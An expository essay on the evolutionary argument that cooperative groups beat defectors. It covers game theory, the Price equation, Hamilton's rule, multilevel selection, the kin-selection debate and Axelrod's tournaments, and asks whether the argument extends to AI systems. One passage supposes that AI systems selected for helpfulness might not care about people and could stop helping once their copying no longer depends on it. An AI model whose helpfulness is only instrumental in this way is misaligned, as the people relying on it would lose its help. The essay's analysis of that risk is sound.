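# Why cooperative groups outcompete non-cooperators: the evolutionary argument and its limits for AI systems

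## The claim that cooperators win, and the terms it needs

The evolutionary argument for cooperation is that groups whose members help one another outgrow, outfight or outlast groups whose members do not, so helping spreads in the long run. Charles Darwin gave an early version, which biologists still quote, in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that a tribe with many members who had courage, sympathy, obedience and fidelity, and who put the good of the tribe before their own lives, "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection". Because tribes had supplanted other tribes at all times and throughout the world, he expected the standard of morality to rise everywhere.

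In the same chapter, Darwin asked how any tribe came to have many such members in the first place. A man who would die rather than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and the bravest men, who went to the front in war, would on average die in larger numbers than others. Within a tribe, natural selection seemed to work against the qualities that won the tribe its wars. Darwin suggested, as a partial answer, that a man learns help commonly brings help in return, and that the praise and blame of his fellows push him towards conduct that serves the tribe. He also supposed that children tend to inherit habits their ancestors kept up for many generations, an idea later biologists dropped. He admitted that it is very hard to judge why one tribe succeeded and another did not, since morality is only one element in success.

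### The argument in premises

Taken step by step, the argument has four premises.

1. Groups of cooperators produce more than groups of non-cooperators, whether the product is offspring, food, goods or victories.
2. Groups compete, and the losers shrink or vanish.
3. The trait passes on, so that later groups and their members resemble the ones that succeeded.
4. The gain that cooperation brings between groups exceeds the gain that a defector makes inside a group.

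If all four hold, cooperation spreads. Some writers on AI infer from this that competing AI systems will come to cooperate with each other, and perhaps with people. Others expect the same competition to favour selfish systems. The first inference requires two more premises.

5. AI systems are under selection of this kind.
6. The cooperating group includes people.

Premise 6 is easy to overlook, because the word "cooperation" sounds friendly to everyone. Darwin's virtuous tribe was a danger to its neighbours.

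Premise 1 is the least controversial. Oxford University Press's *Cooperation and the history of life* (2024), a popular essay, traces the extra output of cooperation to force of numbers and division of labour. Eleven footballers will beat two, but a team of eleven goalkeepers can at best draw 0–0. Colonies of social insects have both advantages, with thousands of workers and a split between the queens, who reproduce, and the castes that do everything else. The essay also describes the cells of a body, which cooperate because they are genetically identical relatives, and tumour cells, which escape the body's limits on growth and multiply at its expense. The favourite example of successful cooperation therefore also contains a defector, and the argument needs an explanation of why such defectors do not usually win.

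### Cooperation, defectors and fitness

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition rules out accidental benefits. An elephant's dung feeds beetles, but elephants do not produce dung because beetles gain from it. Two species of bacteria that happen to feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either, but it would be cooperation if one evolved to produce more waste because its partner then returned more.

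A defector, also called a free rider or cheat, is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. The fitness of an agent or group is the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave.

Some sources define cooperation differently. The same Oxford University Press essay uses the word only for behaviour that requires the cooperator to give something up, and *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* (2025) lists ten types of cooperation, from gifts to hegemony, many of them barely related. The definition of West and colleagues leaves open whether the cooperator gains or loses on balance. That is useful here, because how much the argument relies on premise 4 depends on which of the two happens.

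### Two games that show the difficulty

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe a meeting of two agents in which each does better by defecting and both do worse if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives a version with payoffs in units of fitness:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator receives | 11 | 0 |
| A defector receives | 20 | 5 |

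A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 20 rather than 11 if the partner cooperates and 5 rather than 0 if the partner defects. If we treat each pair as a small group, two cooperators produce 22 between them, a mixed pair 20 and two defectors 10, so premise 1 holds. But the defector in the mixed pair gets all 20.

Which effect prevails depends on who meets whom. Suppose that half the population cooperates and pairs form at random. A cooperator can then expect 5.5 (half of 11), and a defector 12.5 (half of 20 plus half of 5). More generally, if a share *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 11*p* and a defector 5 + 15*p*. The defector's lead, 5 + 4*p*, is positive at every value of *p*, so cooperators dwindle until none remain. If cooperators meet only cooperators, they receive 11 each while defectors receive 5, and cooperation takes over. Biologists say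 there is assortment when cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964, relates how much assortment altruism needs to what the altruist loses and the recipient gains.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. In the version that West and colleagues use, each of *N* players has one unit of a resource and either keeps it or invests it. Each invested unit becomes *m* units, which all players share equally, including those who didn't invest. With four players and *m* = 2, each player ends with 2 units if everyone invests and 1 if nobody does. If three invest and one doesn't, the pot of 6 gives everyone 1.5, and the defector, who also kept the original unit, has 2.5. An investor gets back only half a unit from the one invested, so keeping it leaves a player better off whatever the others do.

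The dilemma exists only when the return, *m*, is smaller than the number of players, *N*. With two players and a return of three, an investor gets back 1.5 for every unit invested, and so gains even when the other player invests nothing. A player who holds back still ends up richer than the investor.

West and colleagues then let groups compete. The richer group reproduces at a rate of 1 and the poorer at some fraction *P* of that, and a player's fitness is his share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's rate. With four players and a return of two, as before, a lone investor among three defectors holds 0.5 of the group's 5 units, which gives him a fitness of 0.1. A defector in a rival group of four defectors holds a quarter of that group's resources, for a fitness of *P*/4. The investor therefore does better than the rival if *P* is below 0.4. So harsh enough competition between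 groups can make up for the investor's sacrifice. But the three defectors in his own group each have a fitness of 0.3, three times his, and the group's next generation will contain more of their kind than of his.

Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a single selfish mutant is enough to start the decline of a group made up entirely of altruists, because the mutant leaves more offspring than the others do. Individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups, so defectors can take over before competition between groups counts against them. Nowak (2006) argues that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it, and discusses five such mechanisms, including kinship, repeated dealings between the same partners, and competition between groups. On this view, premise 4 can't be assumed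 by default, and anyone who relies on it needs to explain which mechanism supports it.

### What counts as selection

Premises 2 and 3 assume that groups can evolve by natural selection at all. The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one. It has three conditions:

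- variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another;
- differential reproduction: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The three conditions don't mention genes or organisms. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, and that one can replace "individual" with "population" without otherwise changing the conditions. This generality lets people apply the argument to companies, or to software that somebody copies and modifies, but they have to check whether each case meets the conditions. A group that does well but leaves no successors resembling it has not been selected in this sense.

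Lewontin also denies that selection needs a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Premise 2 is therefore stronger than selection between groups requires. A cooperative group can raise its share of the population by growing faster while its rivals continue as before. The conclusion that non-cooperators disappear, as Darwin's defeated tribes did, requires the stronger claim that winners displace losers.

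Selection can also act in opposite directions at two levels at once. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle in the cell multiplies and suppresses its normal counterpart. A mould that carries only the abnormal form dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal form, while selection among whole organisms favours the normal one, much as in the dilemma of the brave tribesman. In 1970, Lewontin found a great deal of theory about selection among populations and species, but almost no direct experimental or field evidence for it.

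### Mutual benefit, altruism and caring

People who say that cooperation wins may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

In mutually beneficial cooperation, both parties gain fitness. An animal that joins a herd lowers the risk from predators for itself and the rest of the herd. It has no incentive to cheat, since staying away would only expose it to predators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such behaviour evolves far more easily than altruism and needs no special mechanism such as kinship. Help that a partner later repays also counts as mutual benefit, as long as the helper has a net gain in fitness over its lifetime. Premise 4 is hardly needed for this kind of cooperation, because the defector makes no gain that competition between groups would have to outweigh.

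Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself while its silent companions escape. The sterile workers of an ant colony are the extreme case. Explaining this behaviour requires premise 4.

Biologists disagree about which acts count as altruistic. In the public goods game with two players and a return of three, a player who invests one unit gains half a unit, while a partner who invests nothing gains one and a half. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defends selection between groups, calls such investment weakly altruistic because the actor gains less than the rest of its group. West and colleagues object that a gene's spread depends on its success in the whole population, not just among an animal's immediate companions, so an act that adds to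 the actor's own offspring can spread without any altruism. Under the definition given above, which requires the actor's own fitness to fall, such an act is not altruistic, as West and colleagues argue.

Caring depends on motive. The philosopher Elliott Sober observes that someone who means to harm you but helps you by mistake is not an altruist in the everyday sense, while someone who tries to help you and fails may well be one. The intended benefit doesn't have to be reproductive, either. Giving a volume of Beethoven sonatas to a friend who loves the piano is kind, even though it does nothing for the friend's fitness.

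An act can be altruistic in motive without being altruistic in the evolutionary sense, and the reverse is also possible. A parent who looks after a child out of love has a caring motive but ordinarily loses no fitness, because raising children is how parents leave descendants. A babysitter who works only for the money has a selfish motive, but his work is evolutionary altruism if it helps a stranger's child grow up and the long hours leave him with fewer children than he would otherwise have had.

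The example of parental care matters most for the AI version of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sober's argument that selection may well favour parents who really care about their children over parents who pretend to, because caring parents will probably look after them better. The argument is plausible rather than backed by measurements, but it is enough to show that selection for an agent's own fitness need not produce selfish motives. Selection for helpful behaviour need not produce caring motives either. If people keep and copy the AI systems that help them, helping raises a system's fitness, but the system may not care about anyone, and it may stop helping once copying no longer depends on it.

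### Which evidence bears on which premise

No single kind of evidence reaches all six premises.

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Premise 4: how large the gain between groups must be, and under what assumptions. A model cannot show that a real population meets them. |
| Bodies and insect colonies | Premises 1 and 4: whether cooperation has paid and lasted, and what holds defectors down. |
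| Selection experiments | Premises 3 and 4: whether the offspring of chosen groups resemble their parents, and whether the choice of groups outweighs selection inside them. |
| Companies | Premises 1, 2 and 3: whether cooperative firms produce more, whether their rivals fail, and whether anything passes on their practices. |
| Human groups | Premises 2 and 3 from history; premises 1 and 4 from laboratory games. |
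| Simulated populations of AI agents | Premise 4, for AI agents under rules that the experimenter chose. |
| The way people build, copy and retire AI systems | Premise 5. |
| What AI systems gain from people, and whether they could do without them | Premise 6. |

The distinction between mutual benefit and altruism applies throughout the table. A firm whose employees work well together because each earns a wage is good evidence for premise 1, but it provides little evidence about premise 4 unless someone in the firm could have gained by shirking and did not.

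## Models of selection between and within groups

According to premise 4, the gain that cooperation brings between groups exceeds the gain that a defector makes inside a group. Population geneticists can write this comparison as an equation, which George Price, an American working in London, published in the early 1970s. It follows the share of a population that has some trait, and splits the change from one generation to the next into two terms. The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, writes it as

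*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)

The formula works for any units that leave offspring. In a population that lives in groups of equal size, we can let each group be one unit, and the symbols then have these meanings:

- *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, and *p̄* their share in the whole population;
- *w* is the number of offspring a group leaves per member, and *w̄* the average for the whole population;
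- Δ stands for the change from parents to offspring;
- Cov(*w*, *p*), the covariance, is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member, and measures selection between groups;
- E(*w* Δ*p*) is the average change inside the groups, in which a group that leaves more offspring has more weight, and measures selection within groups.

Cooperators become more common when the sum of the two terms is positive. Defectors do better inside every mixed group, so the second term is negative and the first has to outweigh it. The equation is true of any population because it only rearranges a count of parents and offspring, so it can't be evidence for premise 4. Biologists can still use it to decide what to measure.

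### A worked example

In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in group 1 and two in group 2. A cooperator leaves 5*p* offspring and a defector leaves 1 + 5*p*, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in the group. Everyone in a group benefits equally from its cooperators, but cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
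|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among the parents | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole. A defector always leaves one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group, but eight of the ten cooperators live in the group where everybody does well, and eight of the ten defectors live in the other one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and an experiment with bacteria has reproduced it.

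The Price equation quantifies the two effects. Group 1 leaves 4.2 offspring per member and group 2 leaves 1.8, for an average fitness of 3. Group 1 is 1.2 above average in offspring per member and 0.3 above average in its share of cooperators, while group 2 is below average by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.36 for each group, so the covariance is 0.36. Dividing this by the average fitness gives a between-group term of +0.120.

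In group 1, the share of cooperators falls by 0.038, and multiplying this change by the group's 4.2 offspring per member gives −0.16. In group 2, the share falls by 0.089, and multiplying by 1.8 also gives −0.16. Dividing the average, −0.16, by the overall mean of 3 offspring per member gives a within-group term of −0.053. Adding the between-group term gives +0.067, which is the rise in the overall share of cooperators from 50% to 57%.

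The gain doesn't last if the groups stay apart. In a group with a share *p* of cooperators, the share in the next generation is 5*p*²/(1 + 4*p*), which is smaller than *p* unless the group has no defectors. In group 1, cooperators fall from 80% to 76%, 72%, 66%, 60% and 53% over five generations, and are below 1% by the twelfth. In group 2, they are below 1% by the third. If both groups can grow without limit, the overall share of cooperators rises to 57%, 63% and 64%, then drops to 60%, 53% and 45%, and continues towards zero. By then almost everyone descends from group 1, so selection has little difference between groups to act on.

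Selection between groups uses up the differences it depends on, so those differences have to be renewed. The new groups have to bring cooperators together more than chance would. With the same payoffs, if everyone in a large population mixes and forms new groups of ten at random, cooperators fall from 50% to about 46% of the population in one generation.

### Hamilton's rule and assortment

According to Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the fitness a cooperator gives up, *b* is the fitness recipients gain, and *r* is relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to have the cooperator's trait.

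In the worked example, *c* is 1 and *b* is 5. Eight of the ten cooperators live in the group that is 80% cooperators and two live in the group that is 20% cooperators, so the average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators. The average defector's group is 32% cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is *r*. It is also the share of the variance in cooperation that lies between groups, since the variance is 0.25 among the twenty individuals and 0.09 between the two groups' shares of cooperators. Cooperation spreads if *r* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 0.2, so it spreads in this example.

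The rule also predicts how much cooperation spreads. Van Veelen derives the rule from the Price equation in the form *w̄* Δ*p̄* = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*p*), where Var(*p*) is now the variance among individuals. In the example, *rb* − *c* is 0.8 and the variance is 0.25, so their product is 0.20. Dividing by the average fitness of 3 gives a rise of 0.067, the same as before.

Cooperation does not spread in random groups of ten, because each member makes up a tenth of its own group and *r* is therefore 0.1, below the required 0.2. In random groups of four, *r* is 0.25 and cooperation spreads. But a cooperator in a group of four gives up 1 and gets back 1.25 (a quarter of 5), so it gains by helping, and its help is only weakly altruistic in David Sloan Wilson's sense. In a group of ten, a cooperator gets back only 0.5, which leaves it with a net loss. Evolutionary altruism, which involves such a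 loss, needs more assortment than random grouping provides.

Families are the most familiar setting in which helpers benefit other helpers. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes Hamilton's definition, in which relatedness is one for clones, a half for siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins. Offspring that settle near their parents also end up among relatives without having to recognise them. Helpers don't have to be family, however. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise one another by a visible mark and help whoever has it. Repaying help can also bring helpers together. Hamilton's rule depends on a correlation between the actor and the recipient, so copies of a computer program that dealt mostly with each other would count as close relatives.

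### The haystack model

John Maynard Smith, a British biologist, published one of the first models of group selection in 1964. He imagined mice that live in haystacks. One fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate, and found new colonies in new haystacks.

In Maynard Smith's model, some mice are timid and some are aggressive. A colony of timid mice sends out more mice than a colony of aggressive ones. But in a mixed colony, aggressive mice outbreed timid ones, and Maynard Smith assumed that no timid mice remain by the time the colony disperses. Timid mice therefore come only from colonies that never had a gene for aggression.

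Such colonies are rare. Each mouse carries two copies of the gene, and one aggressive copy makes a mouse aggressive. The founding female and her mate have four copies between them. If half of all copies in the population are timid and mice mate at random, all four are timid in only one colony out of 16. A timid colony then has to send out 15 times as many mice as an aggressive one for the timid copies to keep their share. If a tenth of all copies are timid, only one colony in 10,000 is free of aggression, and it has to send out more than 1,100 times as many. Even when nearly all copies are timid, a timid colony still has to send out about four times as many.

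The timid gene does better if some females mate with males from their own haystack before leaving. A timid female from a timid colony then has a timid mate, and more of the new colonies start without the aggressive gene. This is another case of assortment, caused here by mating among relatives.

According to *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies of group selection and related theories, Maynard Smith's analysis strengthened the view among biologists that group selection requires small groups, little migration, high relatedness within groups, and whole groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Maynard Smith made the last of these a condition in 1976, when he required that groups reproduce, by splitting or by sending out founders, and that they go extinct (*Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, 2016).

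How badly cooperators fare in the model depends heavily on how long the mice stay in the haystack. Maynard Smith in effect assumed that they stay until selection within the colony is complete. In the worked example above, the overall share of cooperators was still rising in the third generation, and groups that dispersed then would have sent out more cooperators than they began with. David Sloan Wilson's trait-group model, described in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, takes the opposite extreme. Individuals compete inside small groups for a single generation, and then the groups disband, mix and re-form. Altruists can persist alongside selfish individuals in this model. However, early dispersal only limits cooperators' losses within groups, and if the new groups form purely by chance, the objection about weak altruism also applies to Wilson's cooperators.

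### Groups that split

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, renew the differences between groups in another way. Their groups never mix, and offspring stay in their parent's group. Each cooperator gives up a payoff of *c* so that another member of its group gains *b*, and individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster. When a birth would take a group above its maximum size, *n*, a random member of the group usually dies. Occasionally, the group instead splits in two, with its members divided at random between the halves, and another group dies, which keeps the number of groups, *m*, constant.

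Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often. Nobody has to assume that selection favours good groups, because the advantage follows from faster reproduction by their members. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperators if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

We can see where the condition comes from by following a single cooperator among defectors. Its descendants must first take over its own group, where defectors have an advantage of about *c*. The effect of this handicap is proportional to *cn*, where *n* is the group size. If the cooperators succeed, their group must then replace the other groups, over which it has an advantage of *b* − *c*. The effect of this advantage is proportional to (*b* − *c*)*m*, where *m* is the number of groups. Cooperation is favoured if (*b* − *c*)*m* exceeds *cn*, which is the same condition.

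In a population of 1,000 divided into 100 groups of ten, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost. If the same population is divided into ten groups of 100, the benefit has to be 11 times the cost.

Migration makes cooperation harder, because a defector that migrates into a group of cooperators can take it over. If a group sends out an average of *z* migrants during its lifetime, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + *z* + *n*/*m*. One migrant per group lifetime raises the threshold for *b*/*c* from 1.1 to 2.1 in the population with small groups, and from 11 to 12 in the population with large ones. If the benefit is five times the cost, four migrants per group lifetime are enough for selection to oppose cooperation even in the population with small groups.

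The result assumes that payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, that groups split rarely compared with how often individuals reproduce, and that *n* and *m* are both large. Selection "favours" cooperators here if a lone cooperator is more likely to eventually take over the population than a mutant with no effect on fitness. In a population of 1,000, that mutant's chance is one in 1,000, so a lone cooperator can be favoured and still nearly always disappear.

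It also matters that the group that dies is chosen at random from the whole population, because a group that splits then usually displaces an unrelated group. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and the neighbours descend from the same parent group, a successful group of cooperators mostly displaces other cooperators. *The cancellation effect at the group level* compares global with local competition between groups and predicts that the resulting loss of advantage will appear in every model where groups compete locally. A species that spreads slowly across a landscape may be closer to this case than to Traulsen and Nowak's model.

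In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, smaller groups aren't always better. The simulations in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* also cover interactions in which two types persist together and others in which whichever type is already common wins. With six groups, raising the maximum group size first made the second outcome more frequent and then less frequent. Adding groups had an effect only up to a point. The ratio *n*/*m* is a good guide to costly help in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but it doesn't generalize to all social interactions.

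### Williams and the case against the good of the group

Before the 1960s, many biologists explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species without asking how it survived selection within the group. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their breeding so that their population doesn't exhaust its food. The biologist George Williams criticized this reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), arguing that biologists shouldn't explain a trait by selection between groups if selection between individuals explains it just as well. For example, an animal that lays fewer eggs when food is short may raise more young than one that lays many and loses them all.

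Williams also distinguished a herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd of deer. If fast deer escape predators more often, a herd with many fast deer will do well, but only because its members are individually fast.

The two-level Price equation doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Suppose that fast deer leave two offspring and slow deer one, wherever they live, and that one herd has eight fast deer out of ten and the other has two. The first herd leaves 1.8 offspring per member and the second 1.2. The between-group term is then +0.06, more than a third of the total change, although no deer has any effect on another. As Martins and Nomura explain, the form of the equation doesn't show at which level selection acts, and individual selection may produce part of the difference between groups. They mention contextual analysis as a possible remedy, which tests whether individuals with the same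 trait do better in some groups than in others. A slow deer leaves one offspring in either herd, whereas a defector in the cooperator example leaves five in group 1 and two in group 2.

A company can succeed because it hired people who would have been just as productive anywhere, or because its people make one another more productive. Only the second is evidence for premise 1, and we can't tell from the company's results alone which is true.

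After Williams, most biologists explained cooperation by kinship or the exchange of help, and regarded group selection as weak or unnecessary. Interest in group selection revived from the 1970s, mainly in the form of multilevel selection, the study of selection acting within and between groups at the same time.

### The dispute of 2010

In *The Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson (2010) reopened the debate, this time by attacking the theory of kin selection. Wilson, an expert on ants, had once been a leading supporter of that theory. Eusociality is the way of life of ants, termites and some bees and wasps, in which some individuals give up part or all of their own reproduction to raise the offspring of others.

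Kin selection theory explains cooperation with inclusive fitness. Nowak and colleagues define the inclusive fitness of an action as its effect on the actor's own fitness, plus its effect on each recipient's fitness multiplied by the relatedness between them. If a worker gives up one offspring to raise three more full siblings, it loses 1 and gains 3 × ½, for a net gain of ½.

Nowak told the Harvard Gazette (*The ties that bind*, 2010) that inclusive fitness theory "rests on fragile assumptions, which rarely hold in nature", and that biologists don't need it to explain eusociality. In his view, ordinary models of natural selection are simpler and explain it better. Zimmer (2010), who reported on the paper for the *New York Times*, found that some biologists praised its attack on the theory while others called it fundamentally wrong.

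In *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, Abbot, Abe and colleagues (March 2011) formally replied to Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, charging that they had misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the empirical literature. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, counts 137 signatories and takes the number as a sign of how central Hamilton's theory still is. The number shows what specialists believed, but doesn't by itself show that they were right.

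The title of a shorter reply by Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011), *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*, is a claim that observation can check. If it is correct, the first workers raised brothers and sisters to whom they were on average as closely related as to their own young. Any small advantage in raising siblings would then have been enough to favour helping.

Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, applied the kind of model that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had used to a wider range of cases. They concluded that all three of the original model's apparently new results were essentially false, and that relatedness is important and causal. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, replied that Liao and colleagues had distorted the original paper and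 modelled hypothetical situations irrelevant to eusociality.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) took the answer to mean that the 2010 paper's claim was only that if relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial, not that relatedness is unimportant. Queller and colleagues found this completely obvious from Hamilton's rule, since holding *r* fixed leaves only *b* and *c* to vary. On this point the exchange favours the defenders of kin selection, because a factor that doesn't vary between two species can't explain the difference between them but may still be necessary in both.

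### Which parts are bookkeeping

Many biologists think kin selection and the modern version of group selection are two descriptions of the same process. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, for example, treats them as equivalent and contrasts both with the older idea that cooperation spreads simply because cooperative groups are fitter. But Nowak lists kin selection and group selection as separate mechanisms, each with its own rule.

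The equivalence is exact in the worked example. The table splits the change in three ways, with values shown before the final division by the average fitness of 3.

| How one divides the change | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection between groups and within groups | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Benefit from the whole group, and the cost of cooperating | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Benefit from the other nine members, and the cooperator's own net cost | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.20 |

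The second and third rows are both versions of Hamilton's rule. In the second, the cooperator counts as one of the recipients of its own help, with *r* = 0.36, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. In the third, only the other nine count as recipients, so relatedness is 0.29, the benefit is 4.5, and the cooperator's own loss is 0.5. No observation could show that one row is right and the others wrong, because all the rows describe the same 60 offspring.

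The same holds for the model that Traulsen and Nowak presented as group selection. Offspring stay in the group where they were born, so members of a group tend to share recent ancestors. A kin selectionist can describe the groups as families and calculate relatedness inside them without changing the benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperation spreads.

Researchers can still miscalculate inclusive fitness by counting the same young twice. Wild and West discuss birds and other animals that help raise others' young and may later receive help themselves. Anyone who credits a helper with both the young it helped to raise and the young that others later help it to raise overestimates the advantage of helping, because the second group already counts towards the later helpers' inclusive fitness. Wild and West make the same complaint about "folk inclusive fitness", a rival measure whose supporters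 want it to replace inclusive fitness in textbooks. In their view, it gives correct predictions only when two errors cancel out.

### Where the equivalence stops helping

Martins and Nomura found 68 studies that took a position on whether the two accounts are equivalent. In 39, the answer depended on the case. Another 14 accepted that the accounts are mathematically equivalent but denied that they are equivalent as explanations, 12 accepted the equivalence without that reservation, and only three rejected it. One author classified all the studies, and the search selected for papers about models, so the figures don't represent biologists in general. They do show that few people who work on these models see a choice between two rival theories.

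Critics of the equivalence often have nonlinear effects in mind. The worked example is unusually simple because each additional cooperator adds the same amount to everyone's fitness. Suppose instead that two hunters can catch a large animal only together. Hunting costs each of them 1, and a hunter receives 2 if the partner hunts too and nothing otherwise. Van Veelen's general version of the rule multiplies the benefit of 2 by a second kind of relatedness, *r* + (1 − *r*)*p̄*, which rises as hunters become more common. If partners meet at random, hunting spreads only when more than half the population already hunts. With *r* = ¼ the threshold drops to a third, and with *r* = ½ hunting can spread from any starting frequency.

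Fitting a straight line to the data can still put this case into the ordinary form *rb* > *c*, and the resulting inequality correctly shows whether hunting increased. But the fitted *b* and *c* change with the number of hunters, so they no longer describe how hunting affects anyone. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that a biologist who fits the line must already know whether the trait increased, and so learns nothing new about the outcome. Van Veelen's version has the same limit, as Allen points out, although its terms describe the interaction better. The ordinary rule can make predictions if a biologist measures costs, benefits and relatedness beforehand and has reason to think that the effects are additive.

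Defenders of inclusive fitness can answer that biologists have used it productively in this way. West, Dewar and colleagues write in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation* that it has given research on cooperation a relatively unified framework, which researchers have tested on organisms from viruses to birds. This is a good reason to keep using the theory, but it doesn't show that Hamilton's rule in its most general form explains anything, since that form holds for every case of natural selection, including cases where *r* is zero.

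The factual disputes are about real populations. Biologists can find out whether the ancestors of ants lived in families of full siblings, how often animals move between groups, whether an additional helper contributes as much as the first, and whether groups split and die out often enough to matter. The answers determine whether cooperation spreads, and they don't depend on which accounting method a biologist prefers.

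Martins and Nomura distinguish models that track how common a trait is among individuals from models that track how common a kind of group is among groups. This distinction matters for premise 2, that groups compete and the losers shrink or vanish. In the worked example, cooperators rose from 50% to 57% although neither of the two groups split or died. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, by contrast, groups of cooperators replace groups of defectors.

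## Models of repeated play, reputation and punishment

Cooperation can also spread without any competition between groups, if an individual who helps now is more likely to receive help later. Biologists call this direct reciprocity when the recipient returns the help, and indirect reciprocity when third parties help the helper because of their good reputation. In both cases the cooperation is mutually beneficial, so it doesn't depend on premise 4.

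### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received 14 entries and added a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. If both players cooperated in a round, they scored 3 points each, and if both defected, they scored 1 each. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator nothing. The program with the highest average score won the tournament.

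Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, the simplest program in the field. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation*, his account of the project, all the entrants knew the results of the first tournament, and tit for tat still won.

Tit for tat can't beat an opponent head to head, because it never defects more often than the other player. Against a constant defector, it scores 199 points over 200 rounds and the defector scores 204. But two tit-for-tat programs playing each other score 600 each, while two constant defectors score only 200 each. Axelrod attributed the success of strategies like tit for tat to the fact that they cooperate as long as the other player does, retaliate against an unprovoked defection, forgive after retaliating, and behave simply enough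 for other players to recognise and adapt to their pattern.

The result also depended on the other entries. Against a program that always cooperates, tit for tat scores 600 points per match and a constant defector scores 1,000. If enough entrants had submitted such programs, constant defection would have won. A tournament with a fixed field also can't show what happens when successful strategies become more common and change the mix of opponents.

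### When repetition protects cooperation

Nowak derives a condition for tit for tat to persist in a population. In each round, a cooperator gives up a payoff of *c* so that its partner gains *b*. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average.

Two tit-for-tat players each gain *b* − *c* in every round, for a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. If nearly everyone plays tit for tat, a rare defector does worse than the others when

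(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

This simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance of another round has to exceed one third. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

Constant defection is also stable, however likely another round is. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses *c* in the first round with each partner and never gets anything back. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each over an average of ten rounds. If players pair up at random, tit for tat then spreads once more than one player in 18 uses it. A few relatives can also start the process. If tit-for-tat players meet each other in 5% of their encounters, they do better than the defectors around them. With the same *b* and *c* but only one round, Hamilton's rule would require a relatedness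 above one third. Repetition therefore greatly reduces the assortment that cooperation needs to get started, but doesn't eliminate it.

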